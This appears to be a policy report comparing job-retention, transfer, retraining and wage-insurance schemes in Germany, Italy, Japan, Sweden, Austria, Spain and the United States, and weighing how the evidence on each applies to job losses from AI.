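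These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and employers may take years to act on a new ability. But they are a reason not to assume that employment trends so far will continue. The newest payroll figures in the Canaries study end in June 2026 and mostly reflect decisions employers made based on earlier, weaker models.

The UK Government Office for Science has described a scenario for 2030 in which only half of the workers replaced by AI find new work. The scenario is a planning exercise, not a prediction, but it shows how the case for job-retention schemes could weaken just as the need for help grew. In 2020, workers who lost their jobs could expect employers to hire again once the restrictions ended. If half of displaced workers never found another job, keeping them on their old payroll for another six months would mostly delay their loss of income.

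In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) predicts that change across the whole economy will take years and probably decades, but that particular occupations will sometimes change quickly and at different times. He expects disruption, but not lasting mass unemployment. On that view, national unemployment could stay near 4% while most of the claims clerks in one town lost their jobs in the same year. A job-retention scheme that started only when national unemployment rose would not help those clerks.

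## Cases where short-time work met permanent job loss

East Germany lost more than a quarter of its jobs in under two years. Schuldt, in *Die Entwicklung auf dem Arbeitsmarkt in den neuen Bundesländern*, counts about 9.7 million people in work there in November 1989 and just under 7 million in August 1991. Of those still employed in August 1991, 1.45 million were on short-time work. East Germany is the closest precedent for a sudden mass loss of jobs to AI, because other governments that paid for short-time work in jobs that were permanently disappearing usually did so in industries that shrank over many years.

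### Two million East Germans on short-time work

The collapse followed the currency union of 1 July 1990, when East Germany adopted the West German mark. Knuth and Mühge (2009), in *Von der Kurz-Arbeit zur langfristigen Sicherung von Erwerbsverläufen*, explain that East German firms abruptly lost their markets in eastern Europe and lost customers at home to West German competitors. Many of the largest employers belonged to the Treuhandanstalt, a state agency that had to restructure, sell or close them.

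Short-time benefit became available on the same day, under unusually loose rules. West German law normally required a firm to show that its loss of work was temporary. Since 1988, a structural version had also covered industries in lasting decline, at first only iron and steel, if the local labour market was in exceptional trouble. *Kurzarbeit in den neuen Bundesländern* (Völkel 1997) reports that the authorities treated both conditions as met throughout East Germany, so firms could claim even if they expected to cut the jobs for good. The employment agency also refunded employers' health and pension contributions in full until mid-1991, so an idle worker cost a firm very little.

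The scheme was also simple to run. An employer could apply for its whole workforce with a list of names, whereas retraining and job-creation programmes needed organisations to deliver them, which East Germany did not yet have. The number of people on short-time work reached 1.7 million within three months and peaked at just over 2 million in April 1991, about a quarter of everyone in work.

Many short-time workers were on zero hours, meaning they kept their contracts but had no work, as in furlough. *Erwerbsbiographische Folgerisiken von Kurzarbeit und Arbeitslosigkeit* (Büchel and Pannenberg, 1992) reports that the share of short-time workers who had lost more than three quarters of their hours rose from 11.8% in September 1990 to 25.8% in March 1991. The March figure represents roughly half a million people. With union-negotiated top-ups, they could receive up to 92% of their previous net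 pay.

The employment agency spent 10 billion marks (5.1 billion euros) on the scheme in 1991, including 2.9 billion marks in refunded employer contributions. Averaged over the year, the lost hours were equivalent to 896,000 full-time jobs, about the same as the number of registered unemployed. The scheme therefore cost about 11,200 marks (5,700 euros) per full-time job's worth of lost hours.

The special rules were due to expire on 30 June 1991. The government extended them to the end of the year, but only in June, when a number of firms had already given workers notice. The number of people on short-time work fell by 290,000 in July and another 160,000 in August. When the rules expired, the number halved to 520,000 in January 1992. A government that wants to extend support has to announce the extension before employers give notice, or some of the layoffs it hopes to prevent will go ahead.

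### Where the East German workers went

A repeated survey of working-age East Germans, which Völkel analyses, traced people who had been on short-time work in March 1991.

| Status | Nov 1991 | Nov 1992 | Nov 1993 | Nov 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In work | 78% | 62% | 62% | 63% |
| Unemployed | 12% | 16% | 18% | 16% |
| In training or retraining | 5% | 9% | 8% | 7% |
| In early retirement | 2% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
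| Other | 3% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| *Women only: in work* | 67% | 48% | 49% | 53% |
| *Women only: unemployed* | 19% | 26% | 31% | 26% |

The first column makes the outcomes look better than they were, because it counts people still on short-time work as being in work. It also counts people in publicly funded job-creation schemes, who made up between 3% and 6% in each survey. By a stricter measure, just under half of the people on short-time work in November of 1990, 1991 or 1992 were back in work on normal hours a year later.

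By comparison, 77% of all East Germans aged 25 to 54 who were working in November 1989 were also working five years later. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the short-time group included older people nearing retirement. But the short-time workers probably did worse than average, since many firms had used short-time work for people they no longer expected to need.

Finding out whether short-time work itself helped requires comparing these workers with people who lost their jobs outright. Büchel and Pannenberg followed 860 people who had full-time jobs in June 1990 and then spent at least a month on short-time work or unemployed by March 1991. Skilled manual workers and employees of large firms were more likely to be on short-time work. Otherwise, personal characteristics hardly influenced who ended up in which group, so the comparison is fairer than most.

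By spring 1991, about a third of the short-time workers and a third of the unemployed had found permanent full-time work, excluding people in training and those who had left the labour market. Among people who changed employer, the two groups were about equally likely to take a less skilled job. Overall, only a quarter of the short-time workers had to accept less skilled work, compared with almost half of the unemployed, but three quarters of the short-time workers who returned to full-time work did so at their old firm.

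Even some workers who returned to their old firm may have lost their jobs later. The Treuhandanstalt often sold firms on condition that the buyer kept a certain number of staff for a fixed period, and Büchel and Pannenberg suspected that some of these jobs only delayed unemployment.

These findings weaken the argument that a retention scheme helps during permanent change by letting people look for work before they lose their jobs. The benefit in Bluedorn and colleagues' model comes from this early search. The East German workers could search early, but over nine months this did not help them find jobs faster. They may have searched less because they were on nearly full pay, or there may have been too few jobs. Between 2009 and 2018, when jobs were easier to find, German firms that reached the time limit lost additional staff mainly to other employers, so the number of vacancies may matter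 more than whether workers are still formally employed.

### Retraining and job-creation companies

People who took part in training were considerably more likely to find full-time work, though they may also have been more determined to find it. But in each of eight surveys between 1990 and 1994, around 80% of short-time workers said they were not in any training, even though labour offices had orders from June 1991 to offer it first to those who had lost at least half their hours. Anyone who refused training without good reason could temporarily lose benefit.

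Völkel identifies two ways the rules discouraged training. For a time, short-time workers received more money than people on the training allowance. The state would also fund a course only once in three years, so workers who did not know which industries would survive had reason to wait. Similarly, a claims clerk who can retrain only once, and can't tell which office jobs AI will have replaced in three years, might sensibly put off choosing a course. Allowing several short courses would make an early mistake easier to correct.

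Many of the workers with nothing to do moved into job-creation companies (ABS companies), which took over their contracts from the old employer. Knuth and Mühge count about 400 of these companies, which at times had more than 100,000 participants. Because of these transfers, the Treuhandanstalt could shrink its firms without waiting for notice periods and offer investors firms with smaller workforces, and the new labour offices avoided a rush of claimants. Some participants cleared derelict industrial sites or built cycle paths, at first on short-time benefit and later in publicly funded jobs.

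The companies did much less for people who stayed on zero hours. In January 1992 they had about 30,000 such workers, who were guaranteed a place until the end of June. The companies were supposed to find them training or subsidised work, but had too few advisers and suitable projects. Some workers also expected the economy to recover quickly and saw little reason to prepare for anything else. Völkel concludes that the companies mostly just administered these workers, and most left when the guarantee ended.

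In 1991 Germany's employment agency confirmed that a separate company could take over workers' contracts and still claim short-time benefit for them. This legal arrangement continued after the emergency and became the basis for the country's transfer companies.

### Italy's extraordinary wage fund

In 1968 Italy created a permanent scheme for firms in prolonged trouble, the Cassa Integrazione Guadagni Straordinaria (extraordinary wage fund). It was originally for large companies but now covers most firms with more than 15 employees, except those in industries with their own funds. A firm must submit a plan for its recovery or reorganisation. Workers receive 80% of the pay they lose, up to a low monthly ceiling that leaves better-paid staff with much less than 80%.

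The main weakness was that support could continue long after recovery was unlikely. Governments repeatedly granted extensions and exceptions, often to prevent mass layoffs in regions with few other jobs. Fiat stopped making cars at Termini Imerese in Sicily in 2011. Attempts to revive the plant failed, and hundreds of its former workers were still receiving wage support more than ten years later. Each renewal may have looked reasonable because another buyer or industrial plan was under discussion, but a worker in his forties when production stopped could spend much of his remaining career on wage support.

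In 2015 Italy limited firms' use of the fund to 24 months in any five-year period in most cases, or up to 36 months if the firm agreed with unions to share out the remaining hours. It also raised the charge on firms that use the fund to 9% of the lost pay in the first year, 12% in the second and 15% after that. If a worker loses 1,000 euros of pay and receives 800 from the fund, the firm pays 90 euros at first and 150 at most. Because the firm pays only 11% to 19% of the benefit, even one with little hope of recovery has a reason to keep claiming.

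The 2015 reform ended support for firms that were closing for good, but a new government brought it back in 2018. The political pressure to do so is easy to understand, because workers at a large factory that closes are a visible group in one place, while the people who might have gained from faster reallocation don't know it.

The main finding on the older scheme was that it preserved jobs and wages only while the money lasted. Later reforms address this by adding training, personal help with job search and a subsidy for employers who hire workers from the scheme. The European Commission notes that nobody has yet evaluated these additions.

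Use of short-time work in Italy is rising again. The authorities approved nearly 560 million hours in 2025, 10% more than in 2024, according to *Industrial Policies in Europe* (Azzola, Malpassi and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by the largest German and Italian union federations. At 1,750 hours per full-time job, that would equal about 320,000 jobs. But the total covers all types of short-time work, not only the extraordinary fund, and firms usually use far fewer hours than the authorities approve. Another 103 firms, with about 131,000 workers, were in crisis talks with the industry ministry.

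### Japan's move away from declining industries

Japan introduced its Employment Adjustment Subsidy in 1975, after the first oil crisis. Employers must pay an allowance to workers they send home for lack of work, and the subsidy normally refunds large firms half of this allowance and smaller firms two thirds. It can also cover training and temporary transfers to other companies.

For about 25 years the labour ministry chose which industries qualified. Some, such as steel, were in lasting decline and received support repeatedly. Critics argued that this delayed workers' move from shrinking industries to growing ones. In 2001 the ministry abolished its list of industries and began to judge each firm by the recent fall in its own output or sales.

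A test based on recent falls in output or sales tends to exclude permanent decline automatically. Suppose a steelmaker's output drops from 100 to 80 and stays there. Compared with the previous year, output is down by a fifth in the first year but unchanged in the second, so the firm stops qualifying. The test is less suitable for job losses from AI, because an insurer that automates its claims handling may have no fall in sales.

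In 2013 Japan's government planned to shift spending from the Employment Adjustment Subsidy to a subsidy for employers who helped departing staff find new jobs. Employers used much less of the new subsidy than planned. In 2016 the ministry tightened its rules after reports that staffing companies had advised employers on how to push workers out, then earned fees for finding those workers new jobs. When the pandemic began, Japan returned to the older subsidy on a huge scale. Its experience suggests that money for moving workers to new jobs can be misused too, particularly if the company paid to find them jobs also advises employers on whom to dismiss.

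### Germany from 2024 to 2026

Germany is now having the same argument about ordinary Kurzarbeit. By September 2024 the scheme covered 268,000 workers, 76% more than a year earlier, according to the European Commission. That was far below the roughly 6 million in April 2020, but the new claims came mainly from manufacturing, where output had been falling for years.

In December 2024 the German labour ministry (BMAS) drafted the *Dritte Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld* (2024), which raised the maximum duration of short-time work benefits from 12 months to 24 until the end of 2025. A year later the government kept the longer limit for 2026, telling the Bundestag that it wanted to avoid layoffs and keep skilled workers. According to the draft for the second extension, trained employees would otherwise become unemployed, and firms would have to recruit and train new people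 once work returned.

That reasoning depends on the work returning. Fitzenberger, Kagerl and Wolter (2026) say in *Transformation angehen statt Kurzarbeit verlängern* that much of it probably won't. They work at the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), the employment agency's research institute, which had already objected to the first extension in December 2024.

Fitzenberger and colleagues attribute part of the slump to an ordinary downturn, with consumers reluctant to spend, but more of it to high energy costs and stronger competition from China, neither of which they expect to pass soon. The IAB forecast that manufacturing would lose 132,000 jobs in 2025 and another 74,000 in 2026. During the pandemic, by contrast, much of the longer support went to services such as hotels and restaurants, which could expect their customers to return.

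Fitzenberger and colleagues also cite the records of firms that used the short-time work scheme between 2009 and 2018. Only about 6% of these firms claimed support for the full permitted duration, and they kept losing staff after it ended. Firms that stopped claiming early made up their staff losses within a year. Fitzenberger and colleagues conclude that long support delays workers' moves to other jobs, and they note that the 2012 extension had no measurable effect on employment.

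But the 6% were probably already in worse trouble, and the researchers concede that the 2012 result may not apply in a more serious crisis.

The IAB's argument that displaced workers would find new jobs quickly is less convincing. It depends on a continuing shortage of skilled workers and an economic recovery. But German unemployment passed 3 million in August 2025 for the first time in ten years, and a toolmaker in a town that depends on one car supplier may have few alternatives. The IAB still has the better case on the main point. The government offered no evidence that firms with a second year of too little work would recover, and recovery becomes less likely with each month that passes without it.

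Supporters of the extension also argue that it gives firms time to retrain staff. Dirk Panter, economy minister of the eastern state of Saxony, made this argument in a statement from the Sächsisches Staatsministerium für Wirtschaft and named AI as one of the reasons. The employment agency, the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, called the extension understandable in its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf einer Vierten Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld* (2025), but wanted firms to use more of the time for training.

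Firms and workers have so far seldom used short-time work for training. In the summer and autumn of 2020, only 5% of workers on Kurzarbeit and 10% of the firms using it spent the lost hours on training. Take-up stayed low between 2022 and mid-2024, even though the state refunded part of employers' social contributions if staff trained. Firms have little need to retrain workers if they expect the old work to return, and little reason to pay for skills that another employer will use if they expect to dismiss them.

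Fitzenberger and colleagues would therefore make firms pay more the longer they claim, and might require training after about six months. They would also encourage workers to move to other employers at that point, as Spain has done. But they acknowledge there is no sound evidence yet on whether such rules work.

Employers and unions both worried about the cost. The employers' federation, the BDA, wanted the government to allow for it in the unemployment insurance budget, and the trade union federation, the DGB (2025), asked whether the federal government could compensate the fund.

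Under the current rules, the limit returns to 12 months on 1 January 2027. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Weisung 202512020 vom 19.12.2025* (2025), an instruction to its staff, specifies that firms can't carry over unused months from the longer limit. A firm on Kurzarbeit since July 2025 will have used 18 months by the end of 2026 and must stop, while one that started in April 2026 will have used nine and can continue for three more. The government adopted the last extension in mid-December 2025, two weeks before the old limit would have expired, so a late change for 2027 is possible.

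### What single cases cannot prove

Nobody knows what would have happened to East Germany's 2 million short-time workers without the scheme. The country introduced it alongside a new currency, mass privatisation, early retirement and large transfers from the west. Short-time work may have prevented an even worse collapse or only delayed the one that happened, and the number of people in work in 1994 fits either possibility.

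Selecting cases of permanent job loss also creates a bias against retention schemes, because people call a loss permanent only after the job has failed to return. If a struggling factory recovers after two years of support, it counts as a temporary loss that the scheme bridged. A list of permanent losses therefore leaves out the doubtful cases that turned out well, and can't show how often support is worth the risk.

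The firms also differed from those now adopting AI. Most of the East German and Italian employers had lost customers or money, and governments owned or rescued some of them. An insurer that replaces its clerks with software may be making record profits. It might pay for better retraining than an East German job-creation company could offer, or it might dismiss the clerks sooner because no government is trying to rescue it.

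## Evaluations of schemes designed for permanent job loss

Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusters and Casualties*, found large differences in lost earnings even among displaced workers with the same employer, education, age and gender. Those who lost little had quickly changed industry, occupation or, especially, region. Those with catastrophic losses eventually made about as many changes, but took longer to make them.

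Some of the quick movers probably had better offers from the start, so hurrying other workers would not produce the same results. Still, the finding is a reason to spend public money on shortening the gap between jobs, which a longer stay on Kurzarbeit does not do. Some schemes pay for advice and job search, some top up pay in a new job, and some retrain workers before the old job ends.

### German transfer companies

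When a large German firm plans mass layoffs, its management and works council negotiate a social plan, an agreement on compensation for the people who will lose their jobs. They can use part of the money to set up a transfer company, which an independent provider runs.

Each worker chooses whether to join the transfer company. *Beschäftigtentransfer stärken!* (Reissert, 2018) explains that workers who join sign a three-party contract with the old employer and the provider. The contract ends the old job and gives the worker a fixed-term job there. It also commits the old employer to pay for advice and training.

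The new job involves no work. The worker is formally on short-time work at zero hours, and for up to 12 months the employment agency pays the same 60% or 67% of lost net pay as under ordinary Kurzarbeit. A top-up from the old employer can raise this to between 75% and 90%, according to *Factsheet for measure DE-1998-1/2502* (Kraemer, 2022). A childless claims clerk who used to take home 2,000 euros a month would get 1,200 from the agency, or between 1,500 and 1,800 with a top-up. The old employer also covers social contributions and holiday pay. The agency pays half the cost of approved measures to help workers move, up to 2,500 euros per person.

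Months in a transfer company do not count against a worker's later unemployment benefit, so someone entitled to a year of that benefit could have two years of support in all. This protects people who need a long training course, but it gives others less reason to find a new job quickly.

Reissert reports that about 60% of transfer company participants are in regular employment after half a year, a better rate than the employment agency achieves with its ordinary clients. But many of those clients have been out of work before or have fewer skills. In *Safety net or helping hand?*, Fackler, Stegmaier and Upward (2023) compared displaced workers who entered transfer companies with those who did not, and found that those who entered did significantly worse afterwards. This is probably because workers with a good offer elsewhere don't join.

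To get around this, Fackler and colleagues compared workers according to whether their workplace had a transfer company, regardless of whether they joined it. Both groups include people with good and poor job prospects, so who chooses to join does not distort the comparison. In an invented example, suppose that 70% of the people laid off at workplaces without a transfer company have a job five years later, compared with 72% at workplaces with one. If half of the second group joined, and the offer made no difference to those who declined, then joining raised the chance of employment by four percentage points (2 divided by 0.5).

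On this comparison, transfer companies had a positive and statistically significant effect on employment five years after the job loss. They had no significant effect on earnings, apart from the extra income they provided in the first 12 months. This is slightly odd, since higher employment normally raises earnings. The additional jobs may have been part-time or badly paid, or the earnings estimate may have been too imprecise to show a modest gain.

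The method works only if workplaces with and without a transfer company are otherwise comparable. Firms that set one up need a works council and enough money for a social plan, and they may also give departing staff larger payments or better references. If these advantages help people find work, the estimated effect of the transfer company would include some of their effect.

A more practical limit is that few displaced workers enter these schemes. Reissert estimates that about a million people a year in Germany lose their jobs through staff cuts or closures, and only about 16,000 enter a transfer company. The number of participants rose during the pandemic from 9,000 in March 2020 to 21,500 a year later, but fell to 14,500 by March 2022.

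The main reason is that the parties have to negotiate each transfer company from scratch, usually in a hurry. Management doesn't want to publicise the firm's problems, and the works council sees saving jobs as its first duty, so both often raise the subject late. Money for training comes out of the same social plan as severance pay, which many workers would rather have. Even the lawyers have a reason to let the talks fail, because workers who join a transfer company leave without a dismissal to contest in court. Reissert cites the drugstore chain Schlecker and the airline Air Berlin as cases in which the parties failed to create a transfer company.

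A profitable insurer that no longer needs 100 claims clerks would be an easier case, because it has the money, a works council and enough departing staff to justify the effort. A translation agency with eight employees that has lost its clients to AI has none of these.

### Job security councils in Sweden

Swedish employers and unions avoid most of these negotiations by paying in advance. Since the 1970s they have set up job security councils through collective agreements. Reissert counts 15 councils, which together cover about 90% of the workforce. Employers contribute between 0.12% and 0.3% of their wage bill, which is 3.60 to 9 euros a month for a worker who earns 3,000 euros a month.

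Redundant workers can use the council's advisers and courses as soon as their notice period begins. The employer releases them from work but keeps paying their wages until the notice runs out. Statutory notice is at most six months, but most collective agreements double it, so someone with long service may have a year to look for a job on full pay. Anyone still out of work after that moves to unemployment benefit and can still get help from the council.

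Support depends on the worker's status, not on the size of the layoff, so it also reaches people from small firms. The council for manual workers helps about 20,000 people in an average year. Between 80% and 90% of those who use the councils find a new job within seven or eight months, generally with little or no loss of income.

That success rate is difficult to interpret without a comparison group. Many redundant workers find jobs within eight months without special help, particularly in a country with long notice periods. The councils cover so much of the workforce that it is hard to find similar workers without access to one. Higher re-employment than in Germany could reflect the councils, the labour market or the kinds of people who lose their jobs.

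It is also unclear how well the levy would cover a sudden wave of layoffs. The council for manual workers covers about 900,000 people. At the top rate of 0.3%, a year's levy would give each of 20,000 redundant workers 13.5% of a year's average pay. In 2009 the council helped more than 60,000 workers, and the same levy would have given each of them only 4.5%. A council can build up reserves in good years, but if AI displaced clerks across a whole industry, the employers who pay into its council would all need help at once.

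### Austria's steel foundation

Austria's labour foundations offer much longer retraining. The first opened in 1987, when the state-owned steelmaker Voest-Alpine was cutting its workforce. Participants start with career guidance, then look for work, retrain or start a business. Retraining can include an apprenticeship or a university degree, and participants can stay for up to four years.

The law extends unemployment benefit for as long as the agreed plan requires, and the foundation adds a small allowance and pays for the courses. In the steel foundation, the employees who keep their jobs contribute 0.5% of their gross pay to support former colleagues. Employers and unions have since created foundations for whole industries, and regional governments have helped to create others for small firms and for the staff of bankrupt companies.

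The economist Rudolf Winter-Ebmer evaluated the steel foundation and found that participants had higher wages and better employment prospects for at least five years after leaving. This is more informative than the foundations' own figure that 70% to 80% of participants have a job immediately after they leave, because the benefits of a long course take time to appear. But steelworkers chose whether to enter, and those willing to spend years retraining may be unusually determined. A foundation that promises a degree could attract stronger candidates, whereas German transfer companies seem to attract weaker ones, so the direction of the bias is hard to guess.

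Long retraining also stakes more of a worker's time on one occupation. A steelworker who trained as an electrician in 1988 could be fairly sure that the trade would still exist when the course finished, but a claims clerk starting a four-year accounting degree can't be as sure about accounting. The foundation's advisers can't predict AI's progress much better than the clerk can.

The Belgian region of Wallonia has a less ambitious version, which offers advice and leaves most training to others. Its centres open near the workplace for about a year after a large layoff. They have one adviser for every 25 to 50 people, which avoids the shortage of advisers that hampered East Germany's job-creation companies. Some advisers are former union representatives from the same firm, whom the workers already trust. Reissert reports that about 70% of participants find work, but again there is no comparison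 group.

### Wage insurance in the United States

Wage insurance replaces part of the pay a displaced worker loses by taking a lower-paid job. The main American scheme was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that ran from 1962 to 2022 for people who lost their jobs because of international trade. Participants could normally draw extended unemployment benefits for up to three years if they trained. From 2009, those aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead, without having to train.

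The payment covered half the difference between the old and the new pay:

annual payment = 0.5 × (old annual pay − new annual pay).

Someone who had earned $50,000 and took a job at $40,000 received $5,000 a year, which brought their income to $45,000. If the new job paid $30,000, the payment was $10,000 a year. Total payments could not exceed $10,000 over two years, so the first worker received support for the full two years and the second for only one. People whose new job paid more than $50,000 got nothing.

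The two years of wage insurance began when the worker found a job or when ordinary unemployment benefit ran out, whichever came first. A person with 26 weeks of unemployment benefit who took a year to find work therefore had only 18 months left. This rewarded people for returning to work early, while the insurance also made low-paid jobs more attractive. The danger was that the scheme might push people into worse jobs than they would have found by waiting.

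In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Kovak and Leive tested this with records of 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms between 2007 and 2014. They compared people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people who lost them just before. Workers aged 49 and 50 have similar prospects, so a sudden difference in their outcomes probably comes from a rule that changes at 50.

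Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which may draw some people out of the labour force. Hyman and colleagues therefore used a second group of workers, whose firms had applied for Trade Adjustment Assistance and been refused. These workers faced the same disability rules but could not get wage insurance at any age. To isolate the effect of wage insurance, the researchers subtracted the change at 50 in this group from the change in the first group.

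| Outcome | Effect of being eligible for wage insurance |
|---|---|
| Chance of having a job in the first two years | 8 to 17 percentage points higher |
| Chance of having a job after four years | No difference |
| Time out of work over four years | 1.26 quarters (about 16 weeks) shorter |
| Earnings over four years, without the subsidy | More than $18,000 higher, or 26% |

These are effects on everyone who was eligible, including people who never claimed. The $18,000 gain is more than three times the subsidy the average recipient received, which was about $5,600. Most of the gain can come from returning to work sooner, as Hyman and colleagues conclude, without any improvement in the jobs. The gain amounts to 10% of what the workers had earned before, which implies that their old jobs paid about $45,000 a year. Sixteen more weeks of work at that rate would bring in about $14,000.

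They found no sign that the new jobs were worse either. Eligible workers were willing to accept lower pay, but they spent less time unemployed, and employers tend to make poorer offers to people who have been out of work for a long time. The two effects may have offset each other. Supporters had hoped that wage insurance would also help people move into growing industries. Most of the displaced workers changed industry, but those with wage insurance were no more likely to do so or to move house, and their first new jobs lasted no longer.

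The comparison group, workers under 50, could draw long unemployment benefits while they trained, so some of the difference may arise because training and long benefits delayed their return to work. Hyman and colleagues varied the generosity of benefits in a model and concluded that their result did not depend on it. That reduces the concern, but a model can't replace a comparison with people on ordinary benefits. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, suggested that wage insurance and the programme's training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. The larger study's employment effect disappears after four years, which is compatible with that.

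Hyman and colleagues calculate that the scheme more than paid for itself. As a rough example, suppose an eligible worker draws the average $5,600 in wage insurance. If the government collects 20% tax on the additional $18,000 and saves 16 weeks of unemployment benefit at $300 a week, it recoups $8,400. The tax rate and weekly benefit are illustrative, and many eligible workers cost the scheme nothing because they never claimed. Governments can't expect such savings from a retention scheme if workers still face the same job search when support ends.

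### How far wage insurance would scale

Just over 30,000 people received the payments between 2009 and 2021, and fewer than 0.3% of people who filed new unemployment claims were eligible. Employers did not know which applicants had wage insurance, so they had no reason to change their offers. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary of the study, warns that employers might offer lower wages if the scheme were much larger. When the government covers half the difference, a worker loses only $500 from a $1,000 cut in the offer, and part of the subsidy goes to the employer.

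A larger scheme could also leave more subsidised workers competing for the same vacancies. Hyman and colleagues found similar effects in areas with high and low unemployment, so wage insurance doesn't seem to need a strong local economy to work. But their data can't show what would happen if most job seekers in a town had it.

Workers in their twenties may respond differently as well. A 50-year-old has fewer years to recover the cost of retraining, so Congress offered this group an alternative. A younger worker who took the first subsidised job might give up a course that would have raised their pay for decades. The formula also can't be applied to graduates who have never had a job, because they have no previous pay.

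Trade Adjustment Assistance also shows how hard it is to restrict help to one cause of job loss. Workers or their representatives had to petition the Department of Labor, whose investigators decided whether trade was responsible. The investigators could demand confidential information from the firm but still needed considerable discretion to separate the effects of trade from those of automation. They approved about 61% of petitions over the programme's life. A scheme limited to job losses from AI would need the same kind of investigation to decide whether AI, rather than trade, was responsible. Wage insurance for all displaced workers would cost more but could pay people without investigating why they lost their jobs.

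Two other schemes had less success, apparently because of their rules. A Canadian experiment offered a random sample of displaced workers in five cities 75% of their lost pay for two years, a higher rate than in the American scheme, but only if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. Many could not, and the experiment had only modest effects. The pilot of the American scheme had the same deadline and also attracted few people.

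Germany offered workers aged 50 or over half of the gap between their old and new pay in the first year and 30% in the second, but they had to apply before they started the new job. When researchers sent eligible people information about the scheme, more of them knew about it but only slightly more used it. The estimates of its effect on employment were too imprecise to be much use. A country with monthly payroll data could calculate the pay gap itself and pay workers automatically, so they would not need to apply.

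### Training during short-time work

Retraining people before their jobs disappear could avoid unemployment altogether. Few German workers on short-time work (Kurzarbeit) retrained in 2020, even though it seems a good opportunity to do so, since workers have free hours that the state is already paying for.

The circumstances of 2020 explain some of this. Many workers were still working reduced hours, and employers could not predict when normal hours would return. A firm that sent someone on a three-month course in June might need them back in July. The restrictions that had stopped the work also left many classrooms closed or half empty.

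The financial incentives were weak too. Germany has often encouraged training by refunding more of the employer's social contributions, but in 2020 it was already refunding them in full for everyone on Kurzarbeit, so employers could not get a larger refund by arranging a course. Workers received the same benefit whether or not they trained. But take-up stayed low even after Germany tied refunds to training in 2022, so money was not the only obstacle.

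Hijzen and colleagues report that, after the financial crisis, France set the benefit for short-time workers at 70% of normal pay, or 100% for those in training. Someone who normally earned 2,000 euros a month and had no work at all would therefore get 600 euros more a month by taking a course. In the pandemic, French firms could also ask the state to help pay for courses.

Spain put more of the incentive on employers. During the pandemic, it offered them extra subsidies for training. Since 2022, firms that use ordinary short-time work for economic or organisational reasons have received relief on their social contributions only if they train their workers.

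According to Fitzenberger and colleagues, France and Spain combined short-time work with training more often than Germany, though it is still unknown whether this helped people keep or find jobs. An employer who must provide a course to qualify for relief may choose the cheapest one, or one that is useful only at that firm. Firm-specific training is nearly worthless to a worker whose job is going to disappear. Austria's education leave, as Reissert describes it, dealt with this by paying only for training that was not specific to the employer.

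### Spain's RED mechanism

In 2021, Spain added a standby mechanism known as RED, which has one branch for recessions and another for structural change in a particular industry. Before firms can use either branch, employers' associations and unions must reach a national agreement, and the government must approve it.

Once the sectoral branch is active, a firm can apply to cut its workers' hours or suspend their work for up to a year, with two possible extensions of six months. Workers receive 70% of the lost pay. The firm must submit a retraining plan, and it gets 40% off its social contributions if it carries out the training.

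To qualify for the relief, the firm must also keep the workers for at least six months after support ends. That rule makes sense in a recession, when it discourages employers from taking the money and then dismissing people. It fits less well with a branch meant to help workers leave a shrinking industry. An insurer that knew it would need half as many clerks in a year would have little use for relief that required it to keep all of them. The rule might suit an insurer that planned to retrain its clerks for other departments, but that insurer may have needed less public help.

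Travel agencies were the first to use the sectoral branch, in 2022, because their business had not recovered after the pandemic. They show how hard it is to tell a temporary loss of work from a permanent one, since some customers were waiting to travel again while others had become used to booking online. If business recovered, it would be hard to tell how much was due to the retraining and how much to the return of tourists.

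Hijzen and colleagues defend requiring a political agreement by arguing that an automatic trigger, such as a given rise in unemployment, would respond only after the first job losses. But unions and employers may also take months to agree, particularly when an industry's large firms are gaining from AI and its small ones are losing business to it.

### Germany's training allowance

Since April 2024, Germany has offered a benefit called Qualifizierungsgeld, which does not require a fall in orders or hours. A firm can use it when structural change means at least a fifth of its staff need new skills, or a tenth in firms with fewer than 250 employees. While staff train, the employment agency replaces their lost net pay at the same rates as Kurzarbeit. The employer pays for the course and can top up the benefit.

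For example, a clerk might spend half the week learning to handle complex claims that the insurer's software can't settle. The clerk would receive the same income as on half-time Kurzarbeit, but the insurer would only have to show that its work is changing, not that it is short of work, so even a firm with record profits can qualify.

The allowance is for people who will stay with their employer. The firm normally needs an agreement with its works council or union that sets out the training and the workers' future at the firm, and each course must last more than 120 hours. These conditions exclude short inductions that the firm would have provided anyway, as well as the clerks the insurer intends to dismiss. For those clerks, the nearest equivalent is a transfer company.

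Such rules will probably limit take-up, as training duties did in the pandemic schemes. Employers that want skilled staff might also have paid for some of the training without the allowance, and a works council can't easily tell which courses those are. The study of transfer companies followed workers for five years after they lost their jobs, but equivalent results for people who started on the training allowance in 2024 won't be available until 2029.

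### The designs ranked by strength of evidence

The ranking below is based on how confidently researchers can attribute later employment or earnings to each design, not on how much good the design does.

| Rank | Design | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | US wage insurance | Comparison of workers on either side of age 50, with a second group to remove other effects of age | Small scheme for older workers who had lost jobs to trade |
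| 2 | German transfer companies | Comparison of workplaces with and without one, over five years | Workplaces that offer one may differ in other ways |
| 3 | Austria's steel foundation | Evaluation of participants' wages and employment over five years | Workers chose whether to join |
| 4 | Swedish job security councils | High re-employment rates | No comparison group |
| 5 | Training during short-time work, including Spain's RED mechanism, and Germany's training allowance | Rules and some figures on use | No reliable estimate of effects on later jobs |

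The evidence on the effects of wage insurance is much stronger than the evidence on transfer companies, because age 50 is a sharp cutoff that workers could not choose, while management and works councils decide whether to create a transfer company. The steel foundation offered far more training, so it could have had larger benefits than either, but the evidence that it did is weaker.

Sweden ranks low partly because it covers almost everyone, which leaves researchers with no comparison group. The designs in the last row could still be good. A government introducing one could start it in some regions a year before the rest and compare what happens to displaced workers in the two groups of regions.

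## Current proposals for AI job loss, compared on cost and design

Nobody has tested the current plans for job loss from AI, and any cost figures are forecasts. Unions in Germany and Britain want versions of short-time work that also cover firms undergoing structural change. Most American plans would instead pay workers after their jobs end.

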